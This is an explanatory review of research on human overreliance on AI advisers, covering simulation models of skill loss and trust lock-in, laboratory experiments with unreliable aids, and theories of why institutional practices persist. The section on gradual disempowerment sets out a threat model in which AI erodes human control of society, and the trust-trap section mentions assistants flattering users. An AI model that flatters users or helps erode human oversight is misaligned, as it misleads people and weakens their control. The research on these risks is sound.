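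Some people keep learning in this model because copiers suffer from their own mistakes. If a hospital saves the cost of a trial but the harm from an outdated score falls on its patients, copying can spread far beyond 56%. Copying would also do more good if people copied selectively and ran their own tests when a copied method seemed to be failing.

In Biswas's model, people also copy their colleagues because seeing them accept an AI's answers unchecked makes it feel normal. The simulation follows 400 people over 100 rounds. With a weak AI and hard tasks, they check the answers 29% of the time if they ignore what their colleagues do. As Biswas strengthens the influence of colleagues' unchecked use, checking falls to 0.2% and the measure of overreliance rises from 0.30 to 0.52. A clerk would need about 345 decisions to collect 100 checked cases at the first rate and 50,000 at the second.

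This collapse happens only when people see others use the AI without checking it and find unchecked use more attractive as a result. When people in the simulation only shared their experiences of the AI, their opinions converged but average overreliance hardly changed. Letting people see colleagues who check can reverse the collapse. A strong version of this measure raised checking from 4% to 100%, while making checks easier raised it only to 12%.

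This simulation ended in the same place whether trust began high or low, so checking can collapse even when initial trust does not lock the population in. Biswas keeps the AI's quality constant, so the simulation does not show how long people would take to notice a decline.

### Losing the skill to decide alone

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different obstacle, the loss of skill, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave human operators to step in when something goes wrong. Operators who seldom do the work lose practice at it, so they are less prepared when they have to take over.

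Skill loss can also keep people deferring to a tool that has got worse. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time at first, and practised staff are right 80% of the time. Years later the tool has fallen to 75%, but the staff, who no longer practise, have fallen to 70%. A manager who compares the two fairly will keep the tool, although the staff would now be more accurate than the tool if they hadn't lost skill by deferring to it.

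Whether relying on the tool is still justified depends on whether retraining counts as an available alternative. Suppose staff working without the tool would recover steadily from 70% to 80% accuracy over 1,000 decisions. They would make about 12 more mistakes than the tool in the first 500 decisions and about 12 fewer in the next 500. After that, they would make 50 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. Retraining is clearly worthwhile over several thousand decisions, but a manager whose superiors look only at the next 500 has a reason not to start.

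The example would not hold if skills survived without practice, or if staff kept practising on some cases. Researchers have measured a decline in at least one skill, detecting growths during colonoscopy.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the process with two quantities that change together. One is a person's skill, θ, and the other is the share of tasks that the person hands to an AI, p. Both run from 0 to 1. In the main version of the model, their rates of change are

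θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

Here θ_AI is the AI's skill, Δ is how strongly skill decays from disuse, and κ is how fast habits adjust. In the first equation, practice raises people's skill and delegation lowers it. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI currently performs better than they do.

Apart from rare borderline cases, people in this model end up either doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything and having no skill left. When θ_AI is 0.5 and Δ is 2, someone who starts with a skill of 0.45 and delegates 40% of tasks loses all skill, while someone who starts at 0.55 and delegates 30% reaches full skill. Improving the AI increases the number of starting points that lead to full delegation and no skill. People who have lost their skill will keep using an AI as long as it outperforms an unskilled person,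 so its quality could fall a long way before they had a reason to stop.

The two extremes appear because people respond to current performance and ignore how delegating affects their future skill. If a rule fixed the share of delegated tasks, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With Δ still at 2, fixing that share at 10% would leave people with a skill of 0.82. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the equations to measurements of real people, so the model shows that such a split is possible but not how common it is.

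### When people and AI learn from each other

In the models so far, the AI does not learn from its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people, who do not talk to each other.

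Qiu and colleagues define trust as the weight each side gives the other's estimates when they exchange them. The AI gives each person's estimate the weight λ1, and each person gives the AI's estimate the weight λ2. A weight of 1 means accepting an estimate's stated precision, and a weight of 0.1 means treating the estimate as a tenth as precise as stated.

The people make one mistake, which is to count evidence twice. They treat the AI's estimate as independent, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. This makes them more confident, the AI absorbs their confidence and passes it on to everyone, and the cycle repeats. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2, so the critical threshold is

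(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's estimate converged on the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false estimate. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 compounds with each round trip. Fifty round trips multiply the weight of an early error by about 0.005 at 0.9 and by about 117 at 1.1, and new measurements arrive too slowly to offset that growth.

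With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. A large population won't necessarily cross it, however, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

The loop would weaken if people accounted for their own influence on the AI, if they checked facts elsewhere, or if the AI had its own sources of information. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group still misses the truth when the trust weights vary slowly, provided that their combined effect stays above the threshold. A hospital could create a similar loop by retraining its score on diagnoses that doctors made after seeing the score.

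The evidence that this happens in real life is weaker. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones, but the researchers do not know why, and a narrower range of ideas is not necessarily less accurate.

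Agreement with an AI can also mislead people about whether to keep using it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call this a trust trap. Their model is about personal assistants and values, not risk scores. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of those values, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. The probability that the user relies on the assistant is

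P(use) = exp(−γ‖V − M‖²)

How often a user relies on the assistant depends only on how closely the assistant matches the user, since E does not appear in the formula. At the default setting of γ = 5, a user who is 0.1 away from the assistant relies on it 95% of the time, even if both are far from E.

When conditions drift steadily, the user ends up behind them by a distance of

v(a + r) / (rw)

where v is the speed of the drift, a is the assistant's pull on the user, r is the rate at which the assistant updates its record, and w is the rate at which the user learns from the world. At the default settings the user is 0.08 behind, twice as far as without the assistant's pull. Making the pull five times as strong increases this to 0.24. But the distance between user and assistant is 0.02 in both cases, so the user has no more reason to stop.

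Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions. Users under a weak pull soon adapted, while those under a strong pull remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Calling this a "trap" slightly exaggerates, because in the basic equations any user who learns from the world at all eventually catches up once conditions stop changing. At the default settings, the remaining distance halves about every 30 steps under the weak pull and every 90 under the strong one.

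Users could escape the trap by judging the assistant on its results, although flattery makes this harder by hiding disagreements. Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that update faster and influence users less when they fall out of step with current conditions. To adjust its influence this way, an assistant would need to know how far out of step the user is, and the trap exists because nobody is using that information.

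### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies, in words rather than equations. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work. A government funded by workers' taxes, for instance, has a reason to educate workers and listen to them. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits.

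Competition drives the process, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. Skills can start to decline even before AI takes over a task, because people who expect AI to do a job stop training for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

Problems in one part of society also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, and might die out. They believe people can still prevent this, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

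Asking the four questions about warrant could fail to reveal such a process at all. Every company that hands a decision to AI might be right to do so, judged by its own interests, because most of the harm falls on everyone else.

The argument relies on the claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response posted online, disputes this. It argues that people would still own the companies and the AI systems, and that governments could tax any income that went to the AIs. Unless the AIs pursued their own goals, AI would probably leave a few people very powerful rather than leave humanity powerless. The response adds that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them.

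Ownership may protect people less than this suggests, since legal authority can outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch does not decide how to spend them. Responding later also depends on people noticing the problem, and the simpler models give several reasons why they might not.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. People who lose work or influence tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

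Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect AI-assisted policing and surveillance to make protest less effective. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people would have to resist while their work still mattered.

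## Laboratory experiments on people whose adviser is unreliable

The models of learning, copying and skill loss make assumptions about what people do when an adviser fails. Experiments can test some of these, because a researcher can set how often an adviser is right, decide whether people find out, and count how often they follow it. Psychologists began with simulated factories and cockpits more than thirty years ago, and their latest experiments use chatbots.

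### Early experiments with automatic controllers

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or through an automatic controller. When faults made automatic control impossible, people took over by hand. But when disturbances undermined manual control, very few switched to the controller, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. So people can persist with a failing method even when they aren't deferring to anything. The faults that made them switch to manual control had disabled the controller altogether, which is much easier to notice than a gradual decline.

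In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people in a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

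When the same kind of monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They monitored the automation badly when they had other work and its reliability stayed constant. Staff on a busy ward with a familiar risk score work under both conditions.

### Chatbots that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those five again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, true or false.

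In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each answer | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
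| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People followed a good adviser more than a bad one when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer advisers who are always wrong.

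The experiments differ in how hard it was to change people's minds. In the first two, participants had felt unsure about the fifth question, and about 40% of them would have switched answers by chance. It is therefore less surprising than it looks that 61% followed an adviser who had never been right. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. After four bad pieces of advice, 21% switched, too few for the researchers to rule out chance.

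The 67% who accepted a false answer from a previously reliable adviser had good reason to trust the adviser over their own certainty. The adviser had just been right four times out of four, while participants who were at least 90% confident in an answer were wrong 45% of the time.

The never-right adviser, by contrast, never gave people a good reason to follow it, so no reason had lapsed. People trusted it highly from the start, without evidence. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the AI had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see failures, rather than building up through successes.

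Participants without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, the adviser won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted a bad argument were no more sceptical of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

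Even with feedback, participants' reliance on the adviser did not match their trust in it. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed the never-right adviser in the last conversation, yet in a survey immediately afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

Part of the effect came from the conversation. In Experiment 3, the AI changed 42% of people's answers when it argued and only 17% when it just stated an answer. A hospital's risk score is more like the bare statement, so the highest figures in the table probably overstate how readily nurses would follow a score against their own view. However, people who received bare statements without feedback were also no better at telling a good source from a bad one.

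### What five conversations can show

Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people in Experiment 3 to receive feedback or no feedback, so the feedback very likely caused the difference. The experiment also shows that repeated use does not, by itself, teach people how good an adviser is. It cannot show how long people would keep deferring if they used the adviser for years.

Five conversations are too few for anyone to forget why they started using a system, lose a skill, or notice an ordinary decline in its accuracy. Four errors in a row are easy to notice, but a tool that slips from 90% to 80% accuracy makes only one extra mistake in ten cases. The clerk who counted a tool's successes would need far more than five cases to detect that decline.

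Years of use could also make people better at judging an adviser. A colleague may point out an error, or a patient scored as safe may come back seriously ill. The experiments gave participants either an immediate, authoritative answer or no feedback, and most real feedback falls between the two. The participants, mostly students in their early twenties, also earned nothing for being right, so they had little reason to check an answer about helium balloons as carefully as a decision about their own health or money.

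### Beliefs that seem not to move

Feedback does not always change how reliable people say a system is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions about grammar, travel plans and the content of images. Each time, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate did not change after 67.3% of the decisions.

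People left their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged after feedback two times out of three, but Biswas and colleagues caution that they may still have learned from it, because a belief can shift without changing the reported number. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed cases. After one more success, the correct new estimate is 9/11, or about 82%. A person who thinks in round numbers will say 80 again, even though they have updated correctly. After a failure, the correct estimate is 8/11, or about 73%, and the same person would probably report a change. In the data, too, people were more likely to change their report when the result was further from what they had expected.

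Biswas and colleagues also compared the size of the changes in people's reports with the size given by a calculation of this kind. A slope of 1 would mean that reports changed fully in line with the calculation. The slope was 0.49 across all the decisions they could classify, which suggests that people learn too little from each result. It was 0.95 among the reports that changed, so the overall slope combines many reports that did not change with a minority that changed by about the right amount. The slope of 0.95 does not prove that people learn well, because it excludes the reports that did not change, where people may have failed to learn.

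A survey of hospital staff about an old scoring system would have the same ambiguity. If the staff's opinion of the system hasn't changed in five years, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may have seen nothing surprising enough to mention.

### When a good adviser gets worse

The closest laboratory equivalent of a reason to defer that has lapsed is an adviser that starts well and then gets worse without warning. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues reanalysed three experiments of this kind in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After every decision, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In one experiment, the aid was 90% accurate for 40 decisions. Its accuracy then fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40 before recovering.

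On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's estimates. In the basic version of the most successful one, a person revises the estimate r after each case by a fraction α of the surprise:

r_new = r_old + α(x − r_old)

Here x is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The winning model runs a slow and a fast version of this rule side by side. People use the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A difference that large suggests that something has changed, so they use the fast estimate instead.

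For students who saw the aid fall to 30%, the average slow rate was 0.04. At that rate, a slow estimate that began at 90% would fall to about 70% after ten cases and 42% after forty, unless the fast process took over. For those who saw the aid fall only to 70%, the average slow rate was 0.01, which would leave the estimate at about 83% after forty cases. A small decline is harder to notice, and people also seem to learn from it more slowly.

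These students did better than the success-counting clerk in that they gave recent cases more weight. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model that weights all cases equally, as the clerk does, best described at most 9% in any condition. But a model with no learning best described many others, including 47% of those who saw the smallest drop. Some of them may have noticed the change and thought it too small to report.

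*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose a chess move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% in the ten trials before the change to 21% in the five after it, then rose to 33% in the last five.

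Players who lose a good adviser will do worse even if they ignore the bad one, so the drop to 21% does not prove that they followed bad advice. But their first choices, made before they saw the suggestion, did not get noticeably worse after the change. The rise of 12 percentage points while the AI stayed just as bad therefore suggests that players had been following some harmful advice and learned to resist it. They had not fully recovered by the end. Among 48 players who had done reasonably well before the change, 8% got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance within ten trials.

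Real systems often decline more gradually. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants had an aid whose accuracy fell by ten points every 50 trials, from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right. A second group had an aid that improved from 50% to 100%.

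Average trust stayed flat in both groups. When the aid disagreed with them, people with the worsening aid became slightly less likely to switch to its answer, and people with the improving aid became slightly more likely to. This could happen even if they had learned nothing about the aid, because as an aid becomes less accurate, more of its disagreements are mistakes, and a person who looks at each image will reject more of them.

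In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the design with 80 people who learned the true answer after every trial. Even with this feedback, participants' trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with a poor one, even at the end, when the initially perfect aid had become the less accurate of the two. The experiment did not measure reliance directly, but participants' scores fell along with the aid's accuracy, which suggests that they kept using it.

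This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose participants made good use of feedback. One explanation is that people may miss a gradual decline because no single moment stands out. That would fit Nguyen's prediction that trust survives slow decline better than sudden failure, although no single experiment here compared the two directly. Another is that people learn about an adviser when their task is to judge it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was, predicted whether it was right and got immediate feedback. They improved steadily, even when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. By contrast, Holland and Neyedli's participants were mainly trying to judge colours, and the people in the flight simulator were trying to fly.

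### Algorithm aversion

Some well-known experiments found that people can also rely on algorithms too little. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than human ones.

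In "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. People in the aversion experiments saw the algorithm err before they chose, whereas those in the appreciation experiments generally had only its advice. Both results follow if trust starts high and falls when people see failures, as Jones and colleagues found. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a possible reason for the fall, that people expect automation to be perfect and so judge each error harshly. That expectation would explain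 why people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. The order of events may also matter. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) discusses the aversion result alongside newer studies in which trust depends on the order of a user's experiences with a system.

In a later paper, Dietvorst and co-authors found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. If a hospital let nurses change an algorithm's score by one point, they might resist it less, but they might also feel that they were exercising judgement when they were mostly deferring.

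People can also come to defer less even when the advice has not got worse. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received AI advice on every question accepted it less and less, even when their own first answer was wrong and the advice would have corrected it. When the AI gave no advice on some questions, experts kept accepting the advice it did give at about the same rate, but the difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant.

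Algorithm aversion shows that people can stop deferring to a machine after they see it make mistakes. But it does not reliably end deference that has outlasted its reasons, because it depends on how visible the errors are and not on whether the alternative is better. The nurse whose score is right about 85 patients in 100 will see 15 mistakes, but will make 25 after abandoning the score. If the score's accuracy later falls to 70 in 100, below the nurse's own 75, the nurse may still keep using it if nobody hears about the extra errors.

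### After the adviser has gone

An automated system can still influence people after it is removed. In "Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases" (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify samples in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the AI's help ended, people who had used it kept making the same errors.

The task was new to the participants, who may have learned it partly by watching the AI, whereas experienced doctors have other knowledge to fall back on. Still, the result makes it harder to check whether a system is worth following. If a hospital asks nurses to judge patients without the system's score, but they learned the job while using it, their judgements may agree with the score because they have absorbed its mistakes. The hospital would then mistake that agreement for independent evidence that the score is accurate.

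In other experiments, people did worse alone after using AI, though not necessarily by copying its errors. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people were substantially better at telling true information from false while an AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items without it declined steadily over four weeks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for direct answers later solved fewer problems and skipped more without it than they had before using it. People who used it in other ways did about as well as before or better. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted direct answers may have differed from the rest in other ways, although all the groups started with similar scores.

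These declines appeared within a single session or a few weeks, faster than most people would expect to lose a skill. Some participants may have been trying less rather than losing ability. Someone who skips a problem because help used to be available can presumably start trying again sooner than someone who has forgotten how to solve it can relearn the method.

### Payment, pauses and explanations

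If people follow bad advice because they don't bother to think, paying them for correct answers should help. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested this in "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026), using reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with accuracy without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

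In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. This improved their performance, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. This matters because an employer can pay for accuracy only if someone eventually finds out which answers were accurate.

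*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried intervening only when a person's trust was unusually high or low. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each case, they gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

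The AI gave people reasons why its suggestion might be wrong when their trust was high, and reasons in its favour when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but pauses did not help people who rejected good advice.

A pause helps only if thinking longer can reveal the error. A doctor may notice on reflection that a diagnosis does not fit the symptoms, but cannot tell by thinking about one patient that a score has become slightly less accurate for all of them. The method also requires a measure of how much a person trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants reported their trust after every case, and attempts to infer it from their behaviour alone were not accurate enough.

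Making people more suspicious in general can also lead them to reject correct advice. Liu's reanalysis includes an experiment in which 244 people judged works of art with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, it lowered their accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who best resisted the wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, because they had rejected some of that too.

Teaching people about their own limits does not clearly help either. In a logic experiment that Liu also reanalysed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to estimate it more accurately, but it did not make people better at resisting wrong advice.

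## How groups pass on a practice without its reasons

Most nurses join a ward after others have decided to use the risk score. They learn on an early shift that a score of 7 means calling the doctor, and a few years later they teach this to new colleagues. The experiments on unreliable advisers could not reproduce this handover, because every participant was there from the first piece of advice. Sociologists and economists have theories about why practices outlast the people who started them, and psychologists have tested some of these theories in miniature organisations by replacing the members one by one.

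### What keeps a procedure in use

The sociologist Philip Selznick argued in *Leadership in Administration* (1957) that people come to value an organisation's procedures beyond their usefulness for the task. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* notes that, in the work of Selznick and his colleagues, organisations often ended up devoted to something different from their original purpose. One study in this tradition, by Sheldon Messinger (1955), followed the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the United States in the 1930s. The movement lost most of its members after Congress created Social Security, but the remaining clubs kept meeting, and social events gradually crowded out the campaign. If nurses have come to take pride in the hospital's score in this way, they would defend it even if a better one cost nothing.

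Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt procedures that the public, the professions and the courts regard as rational, because doing so brings support whether or not the procedures work. Their examples include standard techniques for choosing staff and processing data, whose use "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". If a patient dies, a hospital that has dropped a widely used score has to explain its decision, while one that kept the score can say that it did what other hospitals do, even if the score is poor.

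This account predicts that the hospital will avoid testing the score closely, because a bad result would be awkward, and will replace it quickly if regulators start to favour another. Meyer and Rowan also expect a gap between official procedures and daily work. Nurses might write the score on every chart for the inspectors but decide for themselves which patients the doctor should see. They would no longer be deferring to the score, but an auditor who checked only the charts would think they all were.

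Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, find a contradiction in Meyer and Rowan's account, which describes institutionalised procedures both as so familiar that people take their necessity for granted and as displays that people need not act on. Staff who privately doubt a procedure and keep it for show have not taken it for granted. Tolbert and Zucker explain inertia more simply, arguing that organisations tend to keep the procedures they have because assessing them costs money. Such organisations may fail when new competitors arrive with something better, though a public hospital with no rival nearby may never face that competition.

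Theories of this kind can easily be circular. Zucker (1987) points out that earlier accounts used persistence to define an institution, which leaves nothing for the theory to explain. A useful account has to identify what sustains a practice and what would end it. The political scientist James Mahoney did so in "Path Dependence in Historical Sociology" (2000), which separates the causes that start an institution from the causes that keep it going. He distinguishes four causes that keep an institution going, each of which can fail in its own way.

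| What sustains the practice | How it might work in the hospital | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Managers weigh the costs and benefits and decide not to switch | Competition, or learning that another option is better |
| Function | The night rota and the bed-planning software both need the score | A shock that changes what the wider system needs |
| Power | The computing department gains from the score and controls the budget | The department loses influence |
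| Legitimacy | Staff believe that this is the proper way to run a ward | Staff come to think it improper |

The 2012 trial may have started the practice, but this table does not list it. New evidence that the score misses patients is directly relevant only to whether the score is useful. Managers can accept that evidence and still feel unable to act on it if the night rota depends on the score, much as financial rules came to depend on ratings from agencies such as Moody's.

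### Increasing returns and the typewriter keyboard

A practice can also become harder to leave as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David's "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985). On David's account, the type bars of early typewriters jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession, so the makers arranged the letters to reduce the problem. Later machines did not jam in this way, but typists had already learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines and new typists learned on them. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

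W. Brian Arthur made the general argument in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). In his simplest example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B is worth 4. Every ten further users add 1 to the value of A, or 3 to the value of B. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so later users choose it too. After 100 users A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had chosen it.

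Arthur also considered people with different tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 5, the other half value them the other way round, and each previous user of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once one technology is six users ahead, even people who dislike it choose it, and its rival never gains another user. This happens after 36 choices on average, and which technology wins depends on chance. The popular technology really is better for each of these people by the time they choose, so they are not misreading evidence, unlike the hospitals in an information cascade.

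The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the history and the theory. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they found that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak was probably involved. A more careful study for the US government in 1956 found that typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis respond to Arthur's example by arguing that if B will eventually be worth 34, its owner can pay the first users to choose it and recover the money later.

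Their later article, "Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History" (1995), argues that an inferior choice is a genuine economic failure only if someone at the time could have known of a better option and adopted it at a worthwhile cost. They think few, if any, documented cases meet this standard. It is close to the definition of warrant, which also counts the costs of changing, and it rules out many complaints about old software.

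But the shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. To prove one, a researcher has to know how well the abandoned option would have performed, and people who are locked in seldom collect that information. The remedy of paying early users also needs an owner who expects to profit, and nobody owns the option of letting nurses use their own judgement.

Experience with an old procedure can bias a trial of a new one, even when the trial looks fair. Levitt and March (1988) describe a competency trap, in which people become so practised with an inferior procedure that a better one does worse when they first try it. Suppose nurses catch 80 patients in 100 with the old score. With a new one they would catch 76 in the first month and 85 after a year. The old score would do better in a one-month pilot, but if the hospital kept it for that reason, nurses would catch 5 fewer patients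 in every 100 than they would after a year with the new one.

### Replacing a group one member at a time

In "The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture" (1961), Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group would keep a baseless belief after everyone who started it had left. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People left to themselves said it moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted assistants in groups of two to four people and had the assistants report 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, until the groups contained only real participants.

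The planted belief lasted for several rounds, or "generations", after the assistants had gone, but it faded steadily. Each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to 4 inches than those of the older members, and the next newcomer learned from these lower figures. Starting with more assistants made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest conditions might create a tradition that lasted without fading, but none did.

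In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted belief had been too strange to last. People's own estimates spread over about 7 inches, whereas the assistants' estimates had varied by only one. They therefore had their own assistants give estimates that spread over 7 inches, around either 12 inches (a moderate exaggeration) or 18 inches (an extreme one). Each group had four members, who each called out 30 judgements per generation. The three assistants left one at a time, and the group then continued for eight generations without them. The table shows the percentage of judgements that still fell within the range the assistants had used.

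| Generation without assistants | Moderate exaggeration | Extreme exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met an assistant. Yet 72% of judgements in the moderate groups followed the assistants' example. The members had unknowingly learned it from people who had themselves been misled.

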